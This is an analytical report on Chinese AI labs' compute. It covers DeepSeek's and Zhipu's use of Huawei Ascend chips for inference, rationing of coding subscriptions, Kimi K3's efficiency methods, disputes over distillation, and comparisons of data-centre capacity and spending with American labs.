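Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE results, published in the same month that R2 was due, showed that Ascends could train a model of R1's size. But Huawei's engineers know the chips well and designed their model to suit them. DeepSeek was trying to move methods that it had spent years fitting to Nvidia's hardware, while competing against labs that didn't have to switch. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence of the difficulty of switching than of the chip's limits.

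### DeepSeek's work on Ascend since 2025

Almost everything DeepSeek has published about Ascends since then concerns inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its current models, describes the fused kernel that works in waves and the company's use of TileLang, a language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA. DeepSeek tested the kernel on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascends, according to *DeepSeek V4*, zerofuturetech's blog post about the report. The kernel sped up general inference by 1.5 to 1.7 times, and by up to 1.96 times where quick responses matter most.

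Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran V4 well on the day of its release, and that Huawei had served part of DeepSeek's commercial traffic since that day. When V3 and R1 came out, only CUDA had worked immediately. CANN has improved, but Huawei also had a head start. Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to V4 and withheld it from Nvidia and AMD.

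On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and communication between experts. Shan and Patel see this as an exchange in which Huawei supplies the hardware and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and engineers that make it useful. Huawei's engineers had gone to DeepSeek in 2025 to make its model work, and a year later DeepSeek was writing kernels for Huawei's chips and making them freely available.

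### DeepInfer

DeepSeek serves its models with DeepInfer, software it first released on 20 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added code to serve V4.1 Flash, its lighter model, on Ascend 950DTs. It also published measurements from two hours of live traffic on 128-chip supernodes. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the comparison with a competing product that DeepSeek didn't name.

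| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Rival | Ascend compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Answer tokens written per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Revenue per hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

The rival is probably Nvidia's B200, because DeepSeek's code repository has test results for the 950DT and the B200 side by side. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives values read off those charts. The 950DT processed prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed regardless of batch size. The gap in generating answers depended on how many users each chip served at once.

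| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, both chips are lightly loaded, and speed depends mainly on how quickly the software can start each step. With 256, each step requires much more memory reading and arithmetic, which favours the B200 because it has twice the memory bandwidth and more than five times the arithmetic speed. The 93% is therefore real but not commercially useful, because running chips with so few users is too expensive. In live traffic, each user received about 138 tokens a second, so 7,409 tokens a second per chip corresponds to about 54 users, and the 42% from real use fits the middle of the table.

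The 950DT has 18% of the B200's 8-bit speed on paper but read prompts 37% as fast in this test. Epoch AI generally expects Ascends to fall short of their paper speed, because CANN is much less mature than CUDA. The 950DT did better here because the B200 has more arithmetic units than DeepSeek's service can keep busy, not because CANN is better than CUDA. H100e therefore undervalues the 950DT for inference. The comparison uses an 8-bit speed of 804 trillion operations a second for the 950DT, about a fifth below Huawei's headline figure. DeepSeek may be using a lower grade of the chip, since Shan and Patel say Huawei sells the 950 in several grades because many dies and memory stacks fall short of the full specification.

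DeepSeek's workload helped it reach this result. Requests averaged about 98,400 input tokens, but DeepSeek had 97.2% of them cached from earlier requests, so the chips had to read only about 2,800 new tokens each time. A service that receives mostly new documents would spend more of its time reading prompts, the task at which the Ascend is relatively weakest. Outsiders who use the released code will also get somewhat lower performance than DeepSeek does. Zhong says the release leaves out parts of the full service, including the cache that many machines share and the software that balances load between them. It also lacks some hand-tuned code, and its absence reduces overall speed by up to 5%.

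Profit depends on the price of the chip as well as the revenue it earns. At 118 yuan an hour, an Ascend 950DT priced at 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 88 days of continuous use, ignoring electricity and the rest of the server. A Blackwell GPU would take about 310 days at its price on China's unofficial market, which is about 2.4 million yuan based on the 19 million yuan that buyers pay for a server with eight B300s. At the $40,000 that buyers pay elsewhere, it would take 35 days. Ascends are therefore cheaper for serving this model in China mainly because Nvidia's chips are so expensive there. The cost per token would be the same if an Nvidia GPU cost about 670,000 yuan, or $100,000.

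### GLM-5.3-Flash and the dispute over training

Zhipu makes a similar claim on a larger scale, saying that a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash ran on tens of thousands of Chinese chips at a cost comparable to Nvidia's. The number of chips is plausible, since Zhipu had switched on more than 50,000 for inference in August. Whether the cost is comparable depends heavily on which Nvidia price Zhipu is using, as the DeepSeek figures show, and Zhipu can't legally buy Nvidia's chips at the international price.

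DeepSeek's release and Zhipu's claim don't include measurements of training. Each concerns the company's lighter model, so neither shows what it costs to serve the largest models, such as V4 Pro. Two hours of traffic also doesn't indicate how often the chips break down over months of use.

Practitioners at the Shanghai AI conference in July told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Graylin concluded that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that labs access through partners abroad. He didn't name the practitioners or the labs, so this is informed opinion rather than a count of training runs.

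DeepSeek's disclosures about its training chips fit his conclusion. The V3 report of December 2024 specified 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The V4 report doesn't name the chips used for pre-training, according to zerofuturetech, which considers it almost certain that they were Nvidia's. A senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. An official who supports export controls has a reason to say this, but the timing also supports the claim. Huawei began mass production of the Ascend 950 in early 2026, too late for pre-training a model released in April, and DeepSeek had already failed with the older 910s.

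A shortage of arithmetic speed wouldn't have stopped DeepSeek from training V4 Pro on the 16,000 Ascend 950s it later received. Pre-training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and token:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

At 30% of their 1-petaFLOPS peak, 16,000 chips would finish the training run in a little over three weeks. This is consistent with Liang Wenfeng's remark to investors that the chips were enough for DeepSeek's current generation but not the next. However, the estimate assumes the run succeeds the first time, and it excludes the many experiments a lab needs before starting one. Software problems that slow every experiment delay the lab by far more than three weeks.

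Zhipu's and Graylin's accounts can both be true, because Zhipu is describing inference on a light model and Graylin is describing the training of the largest models. Graylin also says "largely", which allows for exceptions such as LongCat 2.0. Labs benefit from running inference on domestic chips because, as Zhong points out, each service that moves to Chinese chips frees high-end chips for developing the next model. The phrase "trained on domestic chips" is also ambiguous, since a company can use it for a whole training run, for post-training alone or for a small model like GLM-Image.

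The division may not last, because the American rule of November 2026 threatens the offshore chips that training depends on. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They have tested the chips and consider Huawei's software already mature. DeepSeek's plans are more cautious, since the 160,000 Ascends it wants next are for inference.

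## How labs divide and stretch scarce compute

Moving inference to domestic chips relieves only part of the shortage, because a lab simultaneously needs compute to train its next model, run the experiments that show researchers how to train it, and serve users. In 2026 Zhipu and Moonshot turned paying customers away because they couldn't serve them. Chinese labs have also cut the compute needed per token severalfold, but demand at Zhipu grew much faster than the savings.

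### What gives way

User demand varies through the day, so a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour and has spare ones at night. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it moved inference servers to research and training overnight. Over one day, inference used a peak of 278 eight-GPU servers and an average of about 227, leaving nearly a fifth of the peak capacity for other work on average.

Moving compute from training to serving users is harder than the reverse. A pre-training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks, and taking some of them away stops or slows the whole run. The chips may also be the wrong kind, since several labs serve users on Ascends but probably train on Nvidia hardware. Experiments are the easiest work to postpone, but a lab that keeps postponing them will release its next model late.

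Zhipu seems to have protected research compute in the first half of 2026, while it was restricting sales of its main product for most of that time. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports costs of about 620 million yuan for serving cloud customers and 2.13 billion for research and development. GF Securities' brokerage report *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026) puts compute fees at 1.15 billion of the 1.6 billion yuan that Zhipu spent on research a year earlier. If that share stayed the same, research took about 1.5 billion yuan of compute in the first half of 2026, or about 70% of the combined spending on research compute and cloud serving. This split is in money, so it is only a rough guide to how Zhipu divided its chips.

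### Zhipu's 30 billion yuan

Zhipu plans to reverse these proportions. On 16 September, five days after completing a $5 billion financing, its managers told investors that 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) would build 100,000 petaFLOPS of computing power. Zhipu would use 40% of it for training and research and 60% for inference. At full load and list price, the inference share could earn 40 billion yuan a year, which the managers said would repay the investment and cover research (吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*).

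They didn't say whether they meant 8-bit or 16-bit petaFLOPS, which changes the conversion to H100e by a factor of two.

| | If 8-bit | If 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Training and research (40%) | 20,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Inference (60%) | 30,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e |
| Maximum yearly revenue per H100e of inference | 1.3 million yuan | 0.7 million yuan |

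The price suggests that the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic. Zhipu's sum is equivalent to 300,000 yuan per petaFLOPS, and an Ascend 950DT, which does about 1 petaFLOPS in 8-bit, costs more than 250,000 yuan. In 16-bit arithmetic, Zhipu would need about 200,000 of these chips, which would cost 50 billion yuan, excluding servers and buildings. At the estimated cost of Huawei's Horinger site, $4.4 billion would buy about 56,000 H100e, which is also close to the 8-bit figure.

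The revenue per chip isn't far-fetched. On the 8-bit reading, Zhipu expects each Ascend 950DT to earn about 76 yuan an hour, and DeepSeek measured 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices with its lighter model. But DeepSeek measured two hours of real traffic, whereas Zhipu's sum covers a whole year and needs all of the following to hold:

- Every chip works from the first day, and customers keep all of them busy day and night.
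- Customers pay list price. Zhipu's older coding subscriptions include usage worth 15 to 30 times the fee at API prices, so a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays 3–7% of list price.
- Prices hold for a year, although Zhipu itself sells GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.
- Demand exists on that scale. Zhipu's own forecast is for annual recurring revenue of $3 billion (about 20 billion yuan) at the end of 2026, half of the maximum.

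The managers put the theoretical gross margin on inference at up to 80%, but Zhipu's actual margin on its API and subscriptions was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. Xiao Lei, the board secretary, told analysts that the company was aiming for 50% within 12 to 18 months, according to 龙's *智谱电话会：ARR年底指引24亿美元*. He explained that a new cluster costs money from the start but fills up slowly, because engineers have to install the models and then move traffic over. New models also come out so often that some machines are always half-used during a changeover. Even at an 80% margin, 40 billion yuan in sales leaves 32 billion, which barely supports the claim that one year's revenue repays the 30 billion.

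Zhipu also argued that 10 billion yuan would be too little for either purpose. At 30% of peak speed, the 40% share of the smaller budget could pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about a month, compared with about ten days for the same share of the larger one. A month is fast enough for a single run, but it leaves much less time on the same machines for experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning.

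### Rationing

Zhipu began rationing before it released GLM-5, which made the rationing worse. In January 2026, existing users of its subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan, were getting poor performance, and the company limited new sign-ups to 20% of existing levels, according to 1001rss' *Computing constraints force China's Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*.

After GLM-5 came out in February, demand rose tenfold and used up almost all of Zhipu's spare compute within the week, and the company temporarily stopped selling the Coding Plan. It raised the plan's price by 30–60% on 12 February and API prices by 67–100%, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their old price, Li and Cash of Reuters reported. The new API prices were still low by American standards.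 A Hugging Face article, *GLM-5*, lists $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Existing customers also had to wait. Subscribers to the most expensive tier got GLM-5 first, middle-tier subscribers could face limits at busy times, and those in the cheapest tier got access gradually. Zhipu apologised for the slow rollout and for explaining it badly, and offered refunds to the lower two tiers (KrASIA's *Z.ai apologizes for GLM rollout*).

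The pattern returned with GLM-5.2 in June. The unofficial price tracker token-plan.pages.dev recorded that Zhipu put a fixed number of new subscriptions on sale at 10 a.m. each day. Work done between 2 and 6 p.m. counted three times against a subscriber's allowance, while off-peak work counted only once during a promotion, so a programmer who waited until the evening could do three times as much for the same money. Such peak charges move work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle, without adding compute.

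Moonshot ran short even faster. It launched Kimi K3 in mid-July with the model's highest "thinking" effort as the only setting, so every request used a lot of compute. Within 48 hours, requests had nearly reached the limit of its clusters. When it suspended new consumer subscriptions, Moonshot promised to devote all its available compute to existing subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). If it meant this literally, it also took compute away from research, but it may have meant only the machines it uses to serve customers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to reopen sales gradually as it added capacity.

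Both companies can also use other companies' chips. Moonshot published K3's parameters in late July, so any company with enough hardware can run the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this strategy as turning others' computing power into a competitive advantage. Moonshot gives up revenue when users run K3 elsewhere. Zhipu has tried to keep some of the revenue from GLM models run elsewhere by signing revenue-sharing agreements with Chinese and foreign cloud companies, which will offer the models on their own platforms.

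By September Zhipu was telling investors that compute supply was no longer the main limit on its short-term revenue growth. Its sales figures support this. Annual recurring revenue rose from about $530 million at the end of June to $1.6 billion two months later. During those months, Zhipu got more compute, reopened the Coding Plan at a higher price and released GLM-5.3. Xiao blamed the earlier uneven growth mainly on mismatches between compute supply and demand. However, the statement concerned only revenue growth, not research, and Zhipu made it two months before the American rule on foreign data centres, which could affect the company because it rents much of its compute.

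### Getting more from each chip

Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines most of the methods Chinese labs use to save compute.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms that only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are active for any one token. Using all of them would take 27 times as much arithmetic, but the real saving is smaller because a conventional model of the same quality would have far fewer than 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's own estimate is a fairer measure. It puts K3 at about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into quality as Kimi K2, its 2025 model, which had a trillion parameters and 32 billion active. That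 estimate includes gains from changes to the training method and data as well as the design, and only Moonshot has measured it.

The whole model still has to fit in memory, and low precision reduces the space it needs. K3 stores each parameter in 4 bits, so its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes instead of 2.8 and fit on ten or eleven Ascend 950DTs instead of twenty. Rounding a finished model this coarsely usually makes it worse, so Moonshot applied the rounding during post-training and the model learned to work with it, according to the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

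In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token and the KV cache both grow with the length of the text. Labs limit this in two main ways. Sparse attention compares the new token with only a selection of the earlier ones. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, which takes little compute but loses detail. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which draws on the published configuration, K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. For a very long text, this cuts the KV cache by about three-quarters. In 2025, Moonshot reported the same reduction for Kimi Linear, a small test model with a similar mix of layers, along with up to six times the writing speed on texts of a million tokens.

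DeepSeek reduced the compute and memory V4 Pro needs for long texts by compressing groups of earlier tokens before comparing them. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, each new token at a context of a million tokens takes 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2, the previous model, needed. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash mixes sparse and linear attention and has 18 billion active parameters out of 320 billion.

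Caching, which avoids reprocessing text the model has already read, helps most with coding agents because they resend the whole conversation at every step. Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input tokens in coding work come from its cache, and it charges $0.30 per million for these tokens instead of $3.00. If 90% of tokens come from the cache, input costs an average of $0.57 per million. Linear attention makes caching harder. Software can reuse any part of an ordinary cache up to the point where two texts diverge, but linear attention keeps a running summary, which is reusable only if the operator saved a copy at the right place. Moonshot had to write new caching software for K3.

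| Method | Example | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Kimi K3 | 3.7% of parameters active per token |
| 4-bit parameters | Kimi K3 | Half the memory of 8-bit |
| Linear attention in most layers | Kimi K3 | About three-quarters of the KV cache on very long texts |
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% of arithmetic and 90% of KV cache at a million tokens, against V3.2 |
| Caching | Kimi API | Over 90% of input tokens in coding |
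| All serving improvements | Zhipu, 2026 | 80% of the cost per token in eight months |

The savings in the table can't simply be multiplied together. Caching, for example, speeds up reading prompts but not writing answers, and reducing arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for memory. Zhipu's 80% saving is the most useful figure because it covers everything together, though it comes from the company's own accounts of its costs. Zhipu achieved it partly on domestic chips, and its inference cluster now has more than 100,000 of them. Memory was the main constraint there, so its engineers rewrote the serving software to do more arithmetic and move less data, which tripled the hardware's performance.

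Labs can also save compute by reusing a finished model. GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu spent a month on additional post-training instead of pre-training a new model. GLM-5.3 completed more than one and a half times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 in a coding test that Zhipu built itself, so outsiders can't tell how far the gain carries over to other work. Zhipu expects to need a larger base model once post-training stops helping.

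### Why savings don't end the shortage

The compute a lab needs for serving depends on both usage and efficiency:

growth in compute needed = growth in tokens ÷ growth in tokens per unit of compute

Zhipu's token traffic grew more than 40-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while its cost per token fell by 80%. If compute per token fell by the same proportion, Zhipu needed about eight times as much compute to serve its models at the end of August as in January.

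Making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it if usage responds strongly enough to price. If tokens become five times cheaper, a lab needs a fifth less compute when usage rises fourfold, but more than twice as much when it rises elevenfold. Coding agents make the second case more likely than chatbots did, because a person can read only so many answers, whereas a programmer with cheap tokens can let an agent keep retrying or run several at once. Labs also use some of the saved compute for longer texts and more "thinking" per answer.

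Zhipu's growth isn't clear evidence of this effect, since its average API price roughly doubled over the same period. Customers mostly came because the models had become good enough for real programming work. GLM-5.3-Flash is a better example. When Zhipu tested it anonymously on two platforms that offer many companies' models, users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days, and total traffic on the platforms rose by over 20%. But anonymous test models are usually free, and much of the use probably replaced use of other models.

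Greater efficiency is still worthwhile for a lab with a fixed number of chips because it raises the revenue from each one, but it only briefly shortens the queue for compute.

### Learning from rivals' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a small model from a large one. American labs object when competitors distill their models, which their terms of service forbid.

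OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this, and repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the labs had concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

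DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the underlying model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't collected them on purpose. Outsiders can't check either side's account without the labs' training data or Anthropic's records. Both American companies compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic has used the accusation to argue for tighter export controls.

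The exchanges themselves represent very little compute. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges contain 160 billion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The exchanges amount to about 1% of that, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. A lab could also generate that much text quickly on its own chips. Zhipu's Flash model processed that many tokens every 20 to 25 minutes during its test, though most were probably prompts.

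A stronger model's answers are useful because they are more often correct. Suppose a lab wants correct solutions to hard programming tasks and its own model succeeds once in 50 attempts. It needs about 50 attempts per solution, while a stronger model that succeeds half the time needs two. For tasks at the edge of the lab's model's ability, using the stronger model's solutions could therefore cut the attempts needed per training example 25-fold. The saving shrinks as the lab's model improves, and reinforcement learning still needs that model's own attempts.

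MiniMax uses 30–40% of its research and development compute for reinforcement learning and evaluation. Even if distillation replaced half of that work, the company would save only 15–20% of the total, which suggests a ceiling on this kind of saving. The figure leaves out the experiments a lab avoids by copying a method that already works. Those savings could be larger but are much harder to estimate.

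Chinese models are now a source of training data too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts.

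## Resources compared with American labs

How far efficiency can help a Chinese lab compete depends on how much more compute its American rivals have. The largest known American data centre has about nine times as much as the largest known Chinese one. Companies are harder to compare because outsiders have no sound estimate of any Chinese lab's total. But the five leading American labs together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice what ChinaTalk counted for all of China a few months later.

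### Horinger and Colossus 2

The best-documented pair of sites is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger with those in its *Colossus 2* (2026).

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 relative to Horinger |
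|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 13.7 times |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 times |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 times |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 5.6 times |

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute. Colossus 2 uses far more power, and its Nvidia chips do 2.5 times as much computation per megawatt as Horinger's chips.

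Both estimates start from satellite images, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. AI chips give off so much heat that a data centre needs rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the fans and measure them, then estimate each unit's cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The rest is arithmetic:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

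number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The images also show when a building comes into use. At Horinger the evidence includes parked cars and the coloured traces that moving fan blades leave. Epoch AI assumes that chips fill only about 76% of the racks, the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e.

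The method worked well for a Google building in Omaha, where analysts estimated 210 megawatts of cooling from the fans, almost exactly the figure in a permit. It failed at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook one type of cooler for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. An error of up to that size at Horinger would put its share of Colossus 2's compute between 5% and 10%. The Colossus 2 figure is more reliable because SpaceX published chip counts and power in a securities filing.

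A site's computing capacity can depend more on the type of chip than on the power supply. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The power estimate barely changed. Epoch AI cut the capacity estimate because it had concluded that slower chips, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, made up most of the site's chips, rather than Ascend 910Cs.

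The cost estimates are much less informative because Epoch AI multiplies the power of every site by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the chips and the country. The ratio of costs in the table is therefore the same as the ratio of power. Nobody outside Huawei knows what Horinger cost. The same caution applies to the estimate that a full gigawatt would cost Zhipu $38 billion.

The VNET campus that ByteDance may use is larger than Horinger, but its 123,000 H100e are only 11% of Colossus 2's. Larger Chinese sites may exist, since Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute. Among the sites it covers, the largest data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024, a size Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI calculates that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

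### Compute by company

A lab's total computing power matters more than the size of its largest site, because a lab can run experiments and serve users from many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals for five American developers. Epoch AI started with American companies because, according to its *AI Chip Users* (2026), it knows that industry better. Outsiders can trace only separate blocks of the Chinese companies' chips, so their totals are blank in the table.

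| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Largest known block of chips, 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 1,019,000 at Abilene, Texas |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 818,000 at New Carlisle, Indiana |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | |
| SpaceX | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 1,112,000 at Colossus 2, shared |
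| ByteDance | | | 123,000, if the VNET chips are its own |
| Alibaba | | | 32,000 at Zhangbei |
| Tencent | | | |
| Zhipu | | | 35,000–77,000, if its 100,000 Chinese chips are Ascend 910s |
| DeepSeek | | | 8,000 from Huawei, plus Nvidia chips |
| Moonshot | | | |

The estimates for American labs vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a chip count based on the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. According to Epoch AI, the estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for Google and Meta are so wide because analysts have to guess how much of each company's fleet goes to its AI lab.

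The Chinese blocks in this column are too incomplete to add together or to use for ranking the companies. Alibaba's 32,000 H100e, for example, covers only about 213,000 H20s at one site listed by Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. The figure leaves out Alibaba's own accelerators, its other data centres and any compute it rents abroad.

The national total gives a rough upper limit on the average holding of the six Chinese companies in the table. If they had shared all of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have had about 470,000, less than SpaceX, the smallest of the five American developers. Their actual average was lower, because Huawei, Baidu, the state telecom companies, universities and many smaller firms also hold chips. ByteDance probably has much more than a sixth of the total and could rival SpaceX's 2025 total. If so, the start-ups must have far less than 470,000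 each.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, while Google alone owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The American totals are also a year old and have grown a lot since. OpenAI's Abilene site added 255,000 H100e in a single step around 1 November 2026, more than three times Horinger's total capacity.

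### Spending

Large American technology companies spent $156 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or about $24 billion, in the whole year. Alibaba committed in 2025 to spending at least 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of about $19 billion a year. Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese internet companies would spend $70 billion in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*.

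| Measure | American figure | Chinese figure | Approximate ratio for equal periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by large technology companies | $156 billion in one quarter | $70 billion forecast for 2026 | 9 |
| One lab's spending on compute | Anthropic, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | Zhipu, about $0.3 billion in the first half | 60 |
| One lab's revenue | Anthropic, $17 billion in the third quarter | Zhipu, $1.6 billion a year at the August rate | 40 |

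Zhipu's compute figure is approximate because it combines cloud-serving costs with an estimate of research compute. Zhipu has been growing quickly, so a third-quarter figure would narrow the gap somewhat. The rows overlap because much of what Anthropic pays its cloud providers goes toward the data centres in the first row.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 lists about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026 brought in about $23 billion, and Zhipu completed a $5 billion financing in September. Anthropic will have to pay for most of its compute from revenue it hasn't yet earned, but lenders have been willing to finance the buildout. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when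 its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the buildout. Chinese labs have much less income to borrow against. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly ten times as much from AI as the six leading Chinese companies do.

### Why money doesn't buy the missing chips

More money would help any one Chinese lab get more chips, but mostly by leaving fewer for the others. At September's price of 250,000 yuan, DeepSeek's 155 billion yuan would pay for about 620,000 Ascend 950DTs, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei sells everything it makes, so higher bids would raise prices and change who gets the chips, but they wouldn't increase supply until factories expand. Blablová and Rahman point out that American restrictions on chipmaking machines also make large-scale production more expensive.

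On paper, Huawei's 910B offered about as much 16-bit speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100, with a little over a third of the speed at a little over a third of the price (about $16,000 against $44,000). Huawei's newer 950DT compares much worse. At $37,000, it costs about $74,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, while Nvidia's B300, at $40,000, costs about $16,000. The gap is smaller for inference, but a lab that needs raw arithmetic for training pays several times as much with Huawei's chips.

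Nvidia's chips are no cheaper on China's unofficial market. DeepSeek's 155 billion yuan would buy about 65,000 B300s there, or 165,000 H100e. Abroad, the same sum would buy more than five times as much compute, about three-quarters of Colossus 2's. It's also doubtful that smugglers could deliver 65,000 GPUs to one customer. Renting abroad was the cheapest way to get compute, which is why the American rule of November 2026 matters so much.

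### Training compute

The compute used to train a single model is easier to compare than a company's total compute, at least for developers that publish the size of the model and its training data. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the table assumes six operations per active parameter per training token. It uses Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 and Epoch AI's estimates for the other three models.

| Model | Developer | Year | Operations |
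|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴, pre-training only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵, pre-training only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

V4 Pro took about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out nine months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably larger than V4 Pro. It has 104 billion active parameters, so if it was pre-trained on as many tokens as V4 Pro, its pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, still only 4% of Grok 4's total.

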